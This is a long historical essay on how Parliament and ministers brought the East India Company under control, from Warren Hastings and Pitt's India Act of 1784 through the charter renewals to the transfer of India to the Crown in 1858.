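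The governing council split at once. Three of its members, General Clavering, Colonel Monson and Philip Francis, came from England with orders to investigate bribery. The other two, Hastings and Richard Barwell, were senior Company men and among the most likely to be investigated. Decisions went by majority, so Hastings lost most of them at first, and in 1776 he gave his agents in London conditional authority to offer his resignation. But the plan to investigate bribery was weak because it depended on all three newcomers staying alive in eighteenth-century Calcutta. One of them then died, and Hastings's casting vote gave him control. The directors had already accepted his resignation, but he withdrew the authority and got the supreme court's judges to rule the resignation invalid. Inquiries into the worst abuses soon stopped.

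The supreme court did little to protect Indians from the Company's officials. The Act did not say what law the court should apply, and it was unclear about whom the court could try. In one dispute with the court, the council sent sepoys to drive off the sheriff's men, and in 1781 Parliament settled most of the conflicts between the two bodies in the council's favour. The committee found very few cases in which the court had given Indians relief against powerful British subjects. It gave most weight to the case of Nandakumar, a high-ranking Bengali whom the court condemned for forgery while he was accusing Hastings of corruption. The case gave other Indians good reason not to complain about officials.

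The duty to report brought the papers to London, but ministers had the right only to read the Company's correspondence. They could not change the orders it sent to India, and officials there often ignored those orders anyway.

The government had financial leverage over the Company only while the Company owed it money. When the monopoly came up for renewal, North asked the Company for a new loan of £2 million, then £1.4 million, and threatened to let the charter lapse. By 1781 he had settled for a single payment of £400,000, which the Company never paid in full, and three-quarters of any profit left after a dividend of 8 per cent. By then Britain was at war with France and needed the Company's army to defend India. The opposition had also sided with the Company when North made his threats.

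### Hastings stays and Fox's Bill fails

Two Commons committees had reported very critically on India, and by June 1782 the Commons had called for Hastings's recall over his treatment of the Raja of Benares. The directors agreed to dismiss him, but the Company reversed the decision in October.

Accounts differ on who kept Hastings in office. Srivastava writes that the directors changed their minds because Hastings was in the middle of a war he had begun to win. Ilbert writes that the Court of Proprietors kept him in office against the wishes of both the directors and the Commons. Ilbert is almost certainly right, since the committee report of June 1783 also blames the proprietors and accuses them of "open defiance" of the House. Srivastava's reference supports this too, because the volume she cites seems to belong to the series that Bowen identifies as the proprietors' minutes. The argument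 about the war may still have persuaded the proprietors.

The Commons could do little about it, because its resolution was not a law. Under the statutes in force at the time, the Crown could dismiss a governor-general only if the directors agreed, and the proprietors could overrule the directors. Some proprietors had made their money in India under the system the Commons was trying to reform.

Charles James Fox, then governing in coalition with North, responded in November 1783 with a bill to replace the people in charge of the Company. It would have transferred the powers of the directors and proprietors to seven commissioners. Parliament would name the seven in the Act, and for four years the King could remove them only if one of the Houses asked him to. They would control the territories, the revenue and every appointment. Parliament would also choose nine assistants from among the largest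 shareholders to manage the trade. The directors protested that the government was seizing their property and would carry on the trade at the shareholders' risk without their consent.

The bill passed its second reading in the Commons by 217 votes to 103, according to *The East India Company "Interest" and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937). The House of Lords defeated it after George III intervened in person. The Commons censured the King's interference by 153 votes to 80, but he dismissed Fox and North anyway and made William Pitt, aged 24, prime minister. The proprietors voted to thank the towns that had petitioned against the bill. Pitt won the general election of 1784.

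The Company defeated Fox's bill because it had the King and Pitt as allies. Its own MPs could not stop the bill in the Commons, and according to the 1937 study, probably not everyone with Indian interests opposed it. The King and Pitt objected mainly to who would get the Company's powers. Fox's opponents said that he meant to give thousands of Indian appointments to his own party, beyond the reach of the King or the next government. Many people who thought the Company unfit to rule Bengal also thought it safer to leave those appointments with the Company than to give them to Fox. Pitt understood this, and in his own Act of 1784 he left most of them with the Company.

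## Pitt's India Act of 1784 and the Board of Control

Pitt's India Act became law on 13 August 1784. It gave ministers command of the East India Company's government in India and left the directors to choose nearly everyone who served in it. The Company administered India in its own name, and a Board of Control appointed by the Crown supervised the Company. This arrangement, known as dual government, lasted until 1858.

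### The bargain with the directors

After the Lords rejected Fox's Bill, the Company's shareholders knew another bill would follow and tried to shape it. Chandra (1932), in *The Relations Between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners*, describes the terms the Court of Proprietors adopted by a large majority in January 1784, after the directors had met ministers several times. The Company would keep its trade and all its appointments. In return, it would show a minister every dispatch to or from India about government or revenue, and the directors would obey his instructions. Pitt drafted his first bill on these lines, but he had no majority in the Commons and it failed. He won the election that spring and introduced a second bill.

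The Company could hardly demand better terms, because it was behind on its payments to the state. Ilbert lists several Acts that gave it more time. The directors also had valuable powers of appointment to protect, and Pitt, unlike Fox, let them keep these. Their salary was only £300 a year, but each could send several young men to India every year as clerks, army cadets or surgeons. A Commons committee heard in 1809 that a clerk's place would sell for about £3,500. Directors were not supposed to sell places, but even those who obeyed this rule earned the gratitude of many rich families.

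The directors won further concessions while Pitt was drafting the second bill. He had wanted the Board to send secret orders on any part of civil or military government without telling the directors. The Act limited such orders to war, peace and dealings with Indian rulers, and required them to pass through a committee of directors. Pitt had also meant to let only the King recall officials. The directors replied that they could not control employees whom they could not dismiss, and they got the power to recall them too. Pitt admitted that the result was imperfect and called any plan for India "a choice of inconveniences".

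### What the Board could do

The Board's six members were the Chancellor of the Exchequer, a secretary of state and four other privy councillors. Unlike the commissioners Fox had proposed, they could be dismissed by the King at any time, so they changed with the ministry.

The Board could see all the Company's papers. The directors had to submit every dispatch about the government or revenues of India to the Board before sending it, and the Board could approve, reject or rewrite it. The Board could also order the directors to write a dispatch on a given subject. If they produced nothing within fourteen days, it could write the dispatch itself and make them send it. It had no power over trade. Directors who thought an order concerned only trade could appeal to the King in Council, although all six of the Board's commissioners belonged to the Privy Council.

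The directors appointed up to three of themselves to a Secret Committee, which handled secret business. It passed the Board's orders to India without telling the other 21 directors, and from 1786 its members swore an oath of secrecy.

The Act also dealt with the problem that had kept Warren Hastings in office in 1782. Either the Crown or the directors could now dismiss the governor-general or anyone below him without the other's consent. The proprietors could no longer reverse a decision of the directors that the Board had approved.

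In practice one man soon ran the Board. Henry Dundas, a Scottish politician close to Pitt, chaired all but one of its 34 meetings in the first half of 1785, according to *The India Board (1784-1858)* (Foster, 1917). The formal meetings stopped in 1816. By the 1840s the president was the only commissioner with real work to do. The law still required a second signature on important documents, so a junior clerk usually took them to the Lord Privy Seal to sign.

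One of the Board's first important decisions helped a group of private creditors. The Nawab of Arcot, in southern India, owed huge sums to Company employees and others, much of it on very doubtful grounds. The Act required the directors to investigate these debts, and they drafted orders to do so. In October 1784 the Board used its new power to stop this inquiry into corruption. It rewrote the orders to accept the debts as genuine and set aside revenue to pay them. More than a dozen MPs had ties to the creditors, and most of them supported Pitt. Burke accused the ministry of rewarding the creditors for their help in the election.

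The separation between command and patronage was also incomplete. As a courtesy, the directors began to give the president of the Board a share of their appointments, which from 1806 was twice an ordinary director's share. The Edinburgh India Institute's *Henry Dundas and the East India Company* quotes a contemporary description of Dundas's methods as "pillage and patronage". Chandra thinks the stories that he filled India with Scots are greatly exaggerated, since the directors kept most of the appointments for themselves.

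At first the public paid the Board's expenses. From 1793 the money came out of Indian revenues, so the Company was paying the salaries of its own supervisors. In 1800 Dundas asked the Company to buy two houses in Downing Street, one for the Board's office and one for the president to live in. The directors agreed, and had spent about £4,700 by the time Dundas left office and dropped the idea. Foster says the Company then gave him a pension of £2,000 a year in gratitude for his help in prolonging its monopoly.

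### How a dispatch reached India

When a letter arrived from Calcutta about, say, land revenue, the chairman of the directors read it and showed it to the other directors, and a committee told the Company's officials how to answer. The officials then gathered every relevant document into a "collection" for the Board. A collection could run to 15,000 or 20,000 handwritten pages and usually took at least six months to prepare.

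The Act gave the Board fourteen days to return a draft, with written reasons for any changes. This was far too short for busy politicians who had several long drafts to read at once, so the two sides added an unofficial stage. The chairman sent the Board an informal draft, called a "previous communication". The Board's staff and president studied it for as long as they liked, made changes in red ink and sent it back without giving reasons.

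The chairman decided which changes to accept. A committee and then the full Court of Directors approved the revised text before the Company submitted it officially, and the fourteen days began with that submission. The Board already knew what the draft contained, so it could deal with it quickly. If it insisted on a change that the chairman had refused, it had to explain why. The directors could protest, but they ultimately had to sign and send the dispatch. Parliament extended the time limit to two months in 1813, but both sides found the informal stage so useful that they kept it until the Board was abolished.

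The Company's secretary told a parliamentary committee in 1852 that more than half the informal drafts came back unchanged, and that the Board altered no more than 5 per cent of the official ones. These figures are consistent with a strong Board, because its president met the Company's chairman and deputy every week or so, and the Company's officials had little reason to write what they knew he would strike out. Chandra found many more red-ink changes in the drafts of the first four or five years than in later ones.

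The Board could also reverse the usual order and write the first draft itself, as it did with the Permanent Settlement of Bengal, which fixed forever the land tax that each landholder owed. Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786, wanted the settlement, but John Shore, his most experienced revenue adviser, preferred to try it for ten years. In February 1790 Cornwallis announced that the new assessment would become permanent if the directors approved, which made it very awkward for them to refuse.

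Dundas knew that some of the leading directors opposed a permanent tax, so he and Pitt spent ten days shut away at Wimbledon studying the question, helped for much of that time by Charles Grant, a former Company official. The two ministers wrote a dispatch and sent it to the directors, who adopted it whole and issued it over their own signatures. It was the most important decision about Bengal's taxes since the grant of the diwani. Dundas told Cornwallis that the subject had been too large for most of the directors, and that the few who understood it gave way once they knew that he and Pitt had made up their minds.

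By Foster's count, the directors' resistance reached the courts only twice. In 1808 the Board wanted to pay a Major Hart more than the directors thought reasonable for rice he had supplied to the army. The directors refused to sign until 1816, when the court of King's Bench issued a mandamus, an order to perform a legal duty. The court issued another in 1832 over a banking house's claims against the ruler of Hyderabad. The state could make the Company obey without threatening its charter because the people who had to sign lived in London.

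The procedure was much less effective at controlling officials in India. The two voyages, the collection and the drafting took so long that an answer could easily arrive two years after the governor had asked his question. Circumstances had often changed by then, and a governor who disliked his orders could falsely claim a change where there was none.

### The four regiments of 1788

The Act did not make clear whether the Board's power over revenue allowed it to spend the Company's money against the Company's wishes. This became a dispute in October 1787, when war with France seemed likely and Dundas told the Company's chairman that the King would raise four regiments for India. The directors agreed by ten votes to nine.

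The directors soon regretted consenting to Dundas's plan for new royal regiments. The Company had its own European troops, which cost less than the King's troops and let the directors hand out officers' commissions. Company officers also ranked below royal officers of the same grade, and many had seen newcomers from England promoted over them. Dundas offered Company officers 78 places in the new regiments, but the Company had more than 1,800 officers. When the danger from France passed, the directors asked him to withdraw the plan and then cancelled their consent.

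Both sides had a legal case. An Act of 1781 required the Company to pay two lakhs of rupees a year (about £20,000) for each royal regiment sent to India at its request. The directors said that they had withdrawn their request, so the state must pay. The Board answered that the directors could not withdraw it, and that the Act of 1784 also let the Board charge India for whatever troops India's defence required. The directors' lawyers doubted this. The proprietors split 371 to 371 on whether to support the directors, who then won by lot.

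In February 1788, without waiting for a court to decide, Pitt brought in a declaratory bill, which states what the law already is instead of changing it. According to the bill, the Board had held the disputed power since 1784. Opponents objected that Parliament was doing the work of judges, and that Pitt preferred to use Parliament because he had influence there. Dundas replied that a lawsuit could cause fatal delay. He also argued that the Board could spend the whole revenue of India on defence without leaving the Company sixpence for its trade. If he was right, the Company had very little of the commercial freedom that Pitt had promised in 1784.

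The bill won a Commons vote by only 57, an alarmingly small majority for Pitt, and he added four limits to it. One capped the number of royal troops the Board could charge to India. Others barred the Board from raising salaries or granting gratuities unless the directors proposed them and Parliament was told. The last required the directors to give Parliament the Company's accounts every year. Ministers could now make the Company pay for an army, but Parliament had made it harder for them to reward their friends from Indian revenue.

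Pitt admitted during the debates that he wanted all the troops in India to belong to the King. When Cornwallis proposed this transfer again in 1794, the directors refused even to discuss his other reforms, and Dundas dropped the idea. Meanwhile, the Company's officers in Bengal had formed an association to press their grievances, and by 1796 a mutiny seemed close. The Company kept its own army, under ministers' orders, for another sixty years.

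### The trial of Warren Hastings

Hastings resigned and came home in 1785, so the Crown never had to use its new power to remove him. Many MPs still wanted him to answer for what he had done. The Act had created a special court of judges, peers and MPs for offences committed in India, but Ilbert finds no sign that it ever sat. The Act also required returning officials to declare their fortunes on oath, but Parliament repealed that rule after two years. Burke pursued Hastings through impeachment, a much older procedure in which the Commons prosecute and the Lords judge.

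Burke presented his charges against Hastings in the spring of 1786. In June Pitt surprised the House by supporting the one about the Raja of Benares. Pitt thought Hastings had been entitled to demand extra money from the Raja in wartime, but that the £500,000 fine he had planned for slow payment was grossly disproportionate. The House passed the charge by 119 votes to 79, and later passed others. Pitt's motives are still disputed. Hastings's friends among the directors had been obstructing the Board that spring, which probably hurt his case.

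Hastings's trial opened in Westminster Hall in February 1788. Burke called the Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant", a phrase that Srivastava quotes. Hastings argued, as part of his defence, that Indian rulers had always held arbitrary power and that he had governed as they did. Burke answered that nobody could have given him such power, because neither the Company nor the King had it. In Burke's view, a chartered company governed on trust and answered to Parliament for how it used its authority, even in territory it had obtained from the Mughal emperor. The Stuart judges had used a similar idea of trust to take away London's charter, but Burke applied it only to Hastings and left the Company's charter alone.

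The Lords sat on the case for fewer than 150 days in seven years and insisted on strict rules of evidence, which were hard to meet when witnesses and papers had to come from India. Public interest and ministers' enthusiasm faded. Dundas argued in December 1790 for continuing the trial, but by May 1791 he wanted to shorten it. In April 1795 the Lords acquitted Hastings on every charge, with only 29 peers voting.

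The acquittal still left Hastings with legal costs of about £71,000. The proprietors wanted to pay them, but the Board objected, and he eventually received £4,000 a year from the Company and an interest-free loan. He never held high office again. Later governors knew that success in India might not protect them from years of ruinous proceedings at home. During the trial, both Houses also agreed that an impeachment continued after a general election, which settled a legal question important to any long prosecution.

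Impeachment was too slow and expensive to use often for holding individuals responsible, and the Commons never impeached another governor of India. MPs brought charges against Lord Wellesley, a later governor-general, in 1806, but the House eventually rejected them. Governments instead chose different kinds of people for the post and recalled those who displeased them. Cornwallis was a general and a peer who had not made his career in the Company, and he took the post only after Parliament agreed to let him overrule his council. Most of his successors were also political appointees from Britain, who had less reason to make a fortune in India but more power to start a war.

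### The clause against conquest

The Act of 1784 declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". It barred the governor-general from starting a war, or making a treaty that could lead to one, without express authority from the directors or the Secret Committee. Parliament repeated the ban in 1793. In the sixty years after 1784, British governors conquered or gained control of most of the subcontinent.

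The clause had two large gaps. It did not apply if an Indian ruler had begun hostilities or was preparing for them, and the governor-general decided whether this was the case. Philip Francis, Hastings's old enemy on the Bengal council, pointed out in the Commons in 1784 that a governor who wanted a war could always invent such a case. The clause also allowed any war authorised by the Secret Committee, which took its orders from the Board. The clause therefore restrained the Company's officials more than it restrained ministers.

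Wellesley made full use of the first gap. He had sat on the Board from 1793 to 1797 and became governor-general in 1798. Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore, had sought French help, and Wellesley treated this as preparation for an attack. British forces killed Tipu in 1799, and the Company took part of his kingdom. Dundas supported the war. Wellesley also pressed Indian rulers to accept Company troops and pay for them, and took land from those who could not keep paying. In 1801 he took about half of Oudh in this way and annexed the Carnatic, and in 1803 he went to war with the Marathas.

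The Company's debt in India more than doubled while Wellesley was governor-general. The directors objected to the cost and to his habit of ignoring them, but ministers protected him until the Maratha war began to go badly, then sent Cornwallis to replace him in 1805. The directors drafted a dispatch condemning Wellesley's policy, but the Board blocked it. The Company gave back some of the Maratha conquests and kept most of the rest.

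The First Afghan War (1838–42) shows what the Secret Committee made possible. Sir John Hobhouse, the president of the Board, and Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, feared that Russia would gain influence in Afghanistan. Hobhouse sent instructions through the Secret Committee without most of the directors knowing. The governor-general, Lord Auckland, sent an army to put a friendlier ruler on the throne in Kabul. In January 1842, about 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers had to retreat from the city, and almost all of them died or were captured. Indian taxpayers paid for the war, which is usually estimated to have cost about £15 million.

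Hobhouse later told a parliamentary committee that the Afghan war was his own doing and that the directors had no part in it. He was right about the directors but took too much of the responsibility. Auckland announced the invasion on 1 October 1838, before the detailed instructions Hobhouse sent that month could have reached him. Auckland was using the wide discretion that the Secret Committee had given him two years earlier. The Board could keep the war secret from the directors, but it was no better able than they were to direct events in Kabul from London.

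Under the Act of 1784, the directors could still dismiss a governor-general without ministers' consent. In April 1844 they recalled Auckland's successor, Lord Ellenborough, against the wishes of the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel. Ellenborough had been president of the Board three times and treated the directors with open contempt. He had also allowed the conquest of Sind in 1843, which they thought unjust and expensive. Peel and the directors agreed on Sir Henry Hardinge, Ellenborough's brother-in-law, as the next governor-general. But the directors could not undo what Ellenborough had done, and Britain kept Sind.

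### Control or concealment

Opinions of dual government have differed widely. Lord Curzon, a viceroy of India half a century after it ended, thought a committee of madhouse inmates could hardly have designed anything worse. The Board's assistant secretary, who was not a neutral witness, told MPs in 1832 that the system had worked with extraordinary harmony.

The argument for the Act is that it gave ministers command of a large government and its army without their having to buy out the shareholders, take over the Company's debts or win another fight over patronage. After 1784 the Company could no longer keep a governor in office against the government's will. It could delay an order, but it usually lost if the Board persisted. The directors acknowledged in 1813 that the Board's powers were so large that it could have made their work almost impossible by using them "illiberally or vexatiously".

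The case against this arrangement is that ministers could act in the Company's name and leave the public unsure whom to blame. Fox said in 1783 that ministers already used the directors as a "screen". In 1813 the Board made the directors sign a dispatch praising the opening of the Indian trade to competitors, which they had fought bitterly. The directors complained that the dispatch served only to humiliate them. The Afghan War was a far more serious case. In 1839 the government gave Parliament an edited version of its Kabul envoy's reports, leaving out much of what he had written in favour of the ruler it was about to depose. MPs could question the president of the Board about the war, but they depended on him for the evidence.

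Both judgements are fair, but they apply to different parts of the government. Many people in two offices read each dispatch on taxation, courts and appointments, and the directors knew enough to object. The president of the Board could act on war and diplomacy while informing only three directors, who had sworn not to tell the rest. The Act brought the Company under ministers' control, but it did much less to make ministers answer for how they used the Company, and their supervision stopped few of the conquests that Parliament had condemned.

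## The East India Company loses its monopolies and its rule, 1813–1874

Dual government put ministers in command of British India but left the East India Company its trade, its dividends and most of its appointments. Parliament took these away over the next ninety years, mostly at dates fixed in advance. The *East India Company Act 1793* let the Company keep its monopoly and its Indian territories for twenty years from March 1794. Parliament could then end the monopoly if it had given three years' notice. The Charter Acts of 1813, 1833 and 1853 each renewed the Company's powers with large changes.

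Because the Company's privileges expired unless Parliament renewed them, the Company needed a majority to keep them. Fox, by contrast, had needed a majority in both Houses to take powers away from the Company, and he failed. The drawback of relying on expiry dates was the long wait between renewals.

The Company outlasted its privileges. *Memoir on the Affairs of the East-India Company*, a defence of the Company published in 1830, describes how the Company had secured its existence a century earlier. A group of merchants offered to repay the £3.2 million that the state owed the Company and to open the trade to anyone who bought a licence. The Commons rejected their petition by 223 votes to 138. In 1730 the Company gave the state £200,000 and accepted a cut in the interest on its loan from 5 to 4 per cent. In return it got a longer monopoly and an Act making it a permanent corporation even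 if it later lost the monopoly. After that, Parliament could open the trade to competitors by letting the monopoly expire, but the Company would still own its ships and warehouses and could go on trading against them.

### 1813: the India trade opens

The Company had much less to offer in 1813 than it had in 1730. *A Company in crisis*, an account by the news agency IANS of the parliamentary debates before the renewal, lists the promises the Company had broken. Under the Act of 1793 it owed the public £500,000 a year, and critics complained that it had paid only once in nineteen years. It was meant to cut its debt in India from £8 million to £2 million, but the debt had grown to £30 million. The state had also lent it £1.5 million. It still paid its shareholders £630,000 a year. Thomas Creevey, its most persistent critic in the Commons, argued that these dividends were illegal because earlier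 Acts allowed them only out of net profits. The Company's lawyer answered that shareholders had a right to the profits of trade, regardless of what governing India had cost.

Private merchants had meanwhile shown that they could handle the trade. The Act of 1793 gave them limited space on the Company's ships, and in 1802, after two years of resistance, the directors agreed to provide extra ships for them. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP named Sullivan told the Commons in June 1813 that private merchants had carried nearly half the trade between Britain and India since then. Their indigo had sold for more than £15 million in eighteen years. Exports of British cotton goods had risen from an average of £730 a year in the mid-1790s to almost £97,000 a year in 1807–11.

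Napoleon had closed European ports to British goods, so merchants were desperate for other markets. Merchants in Bristol, Liverpool and other ports also wanted to end London's hold on trade with India. At the end of 1811 Lord Melville, the president of the Board of Control and the son of Henry Dundas, told the directors that ministers would not recommend renewing the Company's charter unless private merchants could send their own ships to India.

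The directors replied that their trade and their government were inseparable, because the monopoly produced the trading profits and India's taxes could not pay for its government without them. If they were right, opening the trade would bankrupt British India. But the Company had mixed the accounts of its trade with those of its territories for so long that nobody could tell whether the trade made a profit. Ministers then offered to let it keep the China trade and the tea monopoly, which were generally agreed to supply most or all of its trading profit. After that, the directors could hardly claim that India depended on the profits of the Indian trade.

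The Company's defenders then argued that letting more Europeans into India would be dangerous. Warren Hastings, aged eighty, came to the Commons to give evidence for them, and members stood as he entered. He and other former officials warned that Europeans outside the Company's discipline would abuse Indians. They had some grounds for this, because only the royal courts at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay could try a European for a serious crime, and a victim might have to travel hundreds of miles to give evidence. But Sullivan noticed a contradiction in the Company's case. Its supporters had hinted that they would accept private trade if every ship returned to London, but Europeans would arrive on the outward voyage wherever the ship returned.

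Parliament opened the trade with India to all British subjects and renewed the Company's other powers for twenty years, including its monopoly on tea and on trade with China. The Company had to keep separate accounts for its trade and its territories, so that it could not mix the two at the next renewal. Shareholders would get a dividend of 10½ per cent, and the public would get five-sixths of any surplus and the Company the rest.

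Would-be settlers, traders and missionaries still needed a licence to live in India. They applied to the directors, but the Board of Control could grant a licence that the directors had refused. Supporters of the missionaries had campaigned for access, and the Commons received 26 of their petitions on one day in June.

The Act also renewed the Company's hold on its territories "without prejudice to the undoubted sovereignty of the Crown". North had avoided a fight over that claim in 1773. By 1813 ministers could assert it with little difficulty, because they had controlled the Company's government for almost thirty years.

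### 1833: the Company stops trading

Both Houses of Parliament set up committees on the Company in 1830, well before its charter was due to expire. The Reform Act of 1832 then gave seats to several manufacturing towns whose merchants wanted access to China. Charles Grant, the president of the Board of Control, told the Commons that the nation had made up its mind about the China monopoly.

The UK Parliament's *Government of India Act, 1833* ended the monopoly in April 1834. It also required the Company to close its entire commercial business and sell its goods and warehouses. The Company would no longer trade, but it would govern India for another twenty years, holding its property in trust for the Crown.

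Ministers could have ended the monopoly without compensation, but they had to pay for the Company's commercial property and its right to trade as a permanent corporation. Its shareholders also believed that their trade had subsidised the government of India for years, and settling the accounts between the Company's trade and that government could have taken a very long time. Grant instead offered the shareholders a fixed 10½ per cent a year on their stock, paid out of Indian revenue. From 1874 Parliament could end these payments by giving them £200 for every £100 of stock.

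The stock had a face value of £6 million, so at 10.5% the annual cost was £630,000, or £25.2 million over forty years. Redemption at £200 for every £100 of stock would cost another £12 million. That price was less generous than it looks, because the stock already sold for well above its face value, but the shareholders no longer carried any commercial risk.

The shareholders debated the offer on seven days in April 1833. Some preferred to keep trading with China in open competition, and some objected to charging the annuity to the people of India, but a very large majority voted to negotiate on Grant's terms. They asked for three main safeguards. Ministers agreed that the Company should govern for a fixed term of twenty years, and that if it lost the government after that, the shareholders could demand redemption on three years' notice and the Company could resume trading. Ministers refused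 the third safeguard, which was to have the directors' formal protests against the Board's orders laid before Parliament. The directors had argued that ministers could otherwise overrule them without Parliament finding out.

The two sides also disagreed about the security fund, which the Company would set aside to grow at compound interest until it could pay for the redemption. Ministers fixed it at £2 million, which had to earn about 4.6 per cent a year to reach £12 million in forty years. The directors asked for £3 million, which needed only about 3.5 per cent, but Grant refused and the shareholders gave way. The fund eventually earned about 3.4 per cent. At that rate, £3 million would have grown to more than £11 million, so the directors had judged the risk better than ministers.

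Nobody consulted the Indians who would pay for the bargain. The Spectator complained in June 1833 that it in effect added £12 million to India's debt without their consent. Grant claimed in answer to such critics that the commercial property India received was worth at least as much as the annuity. The shareholders' dividend no longer depended on whether he was right or on how well the Company governed.

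The decision to leave the government of India with the Company was also controversial. James Silk Buckingham, a newspaper editor whom the Company had expelled from India, was now an MP. The Victorian Web quotes him calling it "preposterous" to entrust an empire to a joint-stock association. According to Hansard, another MP wanted a chance to recall the charter after ten years, as the Bank of England's new charter allowed. Grant thought the Company protected India from the constant changes of British party politics.

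Thomas Babington Macaulay, secretary to the Board of Control, defended the plan in his speech *Government of India* on 10 July. He argued that the Commons had neither the time nor the knowledge to supervise India, and that a broken head in a London street interested members more than "three pitched battles in India". He concluded that India needed a governing body independent of the parties. The attendance supported his view of the Commons. A magazine reported that on many occasions fewer than forty members, the minimum for a sitting, were present, and that some of those were asleep. But the same indifference made it easy for ministers to misuse a Company that was supposed to be independent of them, and they had just refused to let Parliament see when the Company's directors objected.

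The bill passed its second reading without a vote. According to Hansard, the Duke of Wellington told the Lords in August that the Company had claimed the right to see every part of the measure before giving up its trade. The Commons had refused to hear the Company's lawyers.

### 1853: no more fixed terms

By the next renewal the Company had no trade to bargain with, but its shareholders still had a contract. The president of the Board of Control reminded the Commons of this in 1852, according to a report in one of Charles Dickens's periodicals, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online. Parliament could not redeem the shareholders' stock before 1874, but the shareholders could ask for their money if the Company lost the government of India sooner. In theory, the state could have had to pay £12 million at an awkward time.

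Some MPs wanted to put off a decision for two years and inquire further. Dickens Journals Online records Lord John Russell's warning that agitation during the delay might bring down the Company's government. Macaulay again supported the ministry's bill and, according to the same source, thought it right that the settlement was not final.

The Charter Act of 1853 left India under the Company's rule but dropped the fixed twenty-year term, so Parliament could end that rule whenever it chose. The Act also cut the number of directors from 24 to 18 and let the Crown appoint six of them. Ministers already supervised the Company through the Board of Control, but this was the first time they had their own nominees among its directors.

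The directors also lost their right to choose India's civil servants, which they had fought to keep in 1784. Parliament opened these posts to competitive examination, under rules that a committee headed by Macaulay drew up in 1854. The Company's college at Haileybury, which had trained the directors' nominees, closed in January 1858. The directors could still nominate most army cadets, but since the trade ended, patronage had been the main reason to become a director. By the mid-1850s few people in Britain had much to lose if the Company disappeared, and the shareholders' income was already safe.

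### The rebellion of 1857 and the argument over blame

In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, killed several of their officers and marched to Delhi. There they proclaimed the elderly Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah, as their leader. The Company had first received the revenue of Bengal by a grant from one of his ancestors. The mutiny spread across northern India, and landowners and peasants joined it in some regions. Both sides massacred civilians. British forces recaptured Delhi in September but did not regain full control until the following year. They tried the emperor for rebellion and exiled him to Burma.

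The soldiers' immediate grievance was a new rifle cartridge, which they believed was greased with beef and pork fat, offensive to Hindus and Muslims respectively. Many of the soldiers came from Oudh, which the Company had annexed in 1856. The Company had also taken over several states whose rulers died without a natural heir, refusing to recognise their adopted sons. In July 1857 Benjamin Disraeli told the Commons that such policies had provoked a national revolt, and that greased cartridges alone could not have done so. Others blamed lax discipline, missionaries or the small number of European troops.

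The Company's critics in Britain objected mainly to its form of government. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, introduced a bill in February 1858 to transfer India to the Crown. He argued that dual government was slow and confusing, and that Parliament could not properly hold a company's directors responsible for an empire.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote the Company's reply. He had worked in its London office since 1823 and had risen to head the department that drafted dispatches to India. His petition to Parliament pointed out that ministers had held the deciding voice since 1784, so if the government of India had caused the rebellion, they were at least as much to blame as the directors. Mill argued that it made no sense to punish the directors, who had less power, by giving the ministers full control. He also feared that Indians would take a change of government during the war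 as a threat to their religions.

He was right about the blame, since the directors and ministers had both approved the annexation of Oudh, and neither could have carried it out if the other had opposed it. But his argument weakened his case for keeping the Company, because if ministers had made the important decisions, its directors had been a poor check on them.

Mill's stronger argument was that the minister who replaced the Company would answer to British voters, who knew little about India and did not suffer from his mistakes. Indians could not vote him out. Mill thought they would do better under experienced administrators who stayed in their posts when governments changed. He developed the point in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), but never explained very convincingly what would make such administrators govern in Indians' interests.

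Palmerston's bill passed its second reading by a large majority, but he soon fell from office over an unrelated bill. Disraeli, as a minister in the next government, proposed a council for India that included members elected by residents of Manchester and other large towns. After the Easter recess nobody would defend the proposal. Lord Stanley then introduced a third bill, which became the Government of India Act 1858. The two governments had taken six months to decide how to replace the Company, but by then neither wanted to save it. Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* attributes the ease of the change to the earlier Acts, which had greatly weakened the Company by 1853.

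### What passed to the Crown

UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India* received royal assent on 2 August 1858 and took effect thirty days later. It transferred the Company's territories, revenues, property, contracts and treaties to the Queen. A secretary of state took over the powers of the directors and the Board of Control, which was abolished. The Company's London officials and the Board's staff became his department. In India, every official and soldier kept his job, and existing orders stayed in force until changed. The state could take over the Company so quickly because it had supervised its work for 74 years and did not have to rebuild any of it.

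The Act charged all the Company's debts, and the shareholders' dividend, to the revenues of India alone, so British taxpayers paid nothing for the takeover or the debts that came with it. The shareholders kept their right to demand early redemption but had no reason to use it. £100 of East India stock paid £10 10s a year, while the £200 from redeeming it would have earned only six or seven pounds in British government stock.

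Parliament partly accepted Mill's case for experienced advisers. It gave the secretary of state a fifteen-member Council of India, and the directors elected seven of the first members from among themselves. Most members had to have spent at least ten years in India. Members could be removed only if both Houses asked for it, so they did not change with the government. The secretary of state needed a majority of the council to spend Indian revenue. He could overrule it on most other matters, but had to record his reasons.

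The Secretary of State for India could also send secret orders about war and diplomacy without showing them to his council, as the Board had done with the directors, but Parliament added two safeguards. Ministers had to tell both Houses within about three months if they ordered the start of hostilities. Except in an emergency, they also needed Parliament's consent to spend Indian revenue on fighting beyond India's frontiers. The second safeguard proved weak when Britain invaded Afghanistan again in 1878, because ministers asked for consent after the war had begun and their majority gave it.

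### The soldiers who refused the transfer

The Act moved the Company's forces into the Queen's on unchanged terms of service. Several thousand of the Company's European soldiers objected. They had enlisted with the Company, and they argued that Parliament could not transfer them to a new employer without asking them. They wanted to re-enlist and receive the signing-on bounty that recruits normally got.

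The government refused to pay the bounty, and in 1859 the Company's European soldiers protested at several stations, some by refusing duty. The authorities could not easily use force against European troops so soon after the rebellion, so they offered a discharge to anyone who wanted one. About 10,000 men accepted, most of the force. Shipping them home and replacing them probably cost far more than the bounty would have.

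In 1860 Parliament ended the separate European force in India, and an Act of August 1861, listed by the British Library, allowed the remaining men to enlist in the regular army. The Company's small navy lasted until 1863. None of the protesters tried to restore the Company's rule. They objected over pay and consent, and the state could settle the dispute by letting them leave.

### What changed for Indians

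Queen Victoria's proclamation of 1 November 1858 promised Indians religious freedom, respect for treaties with their princes, and fair access to public office. The promise to the princes made the most immediate difference, as the new government recognized the princes' adopted heirs and largely stopped annexing Indian states. Several hundred of these states survived until 1947.

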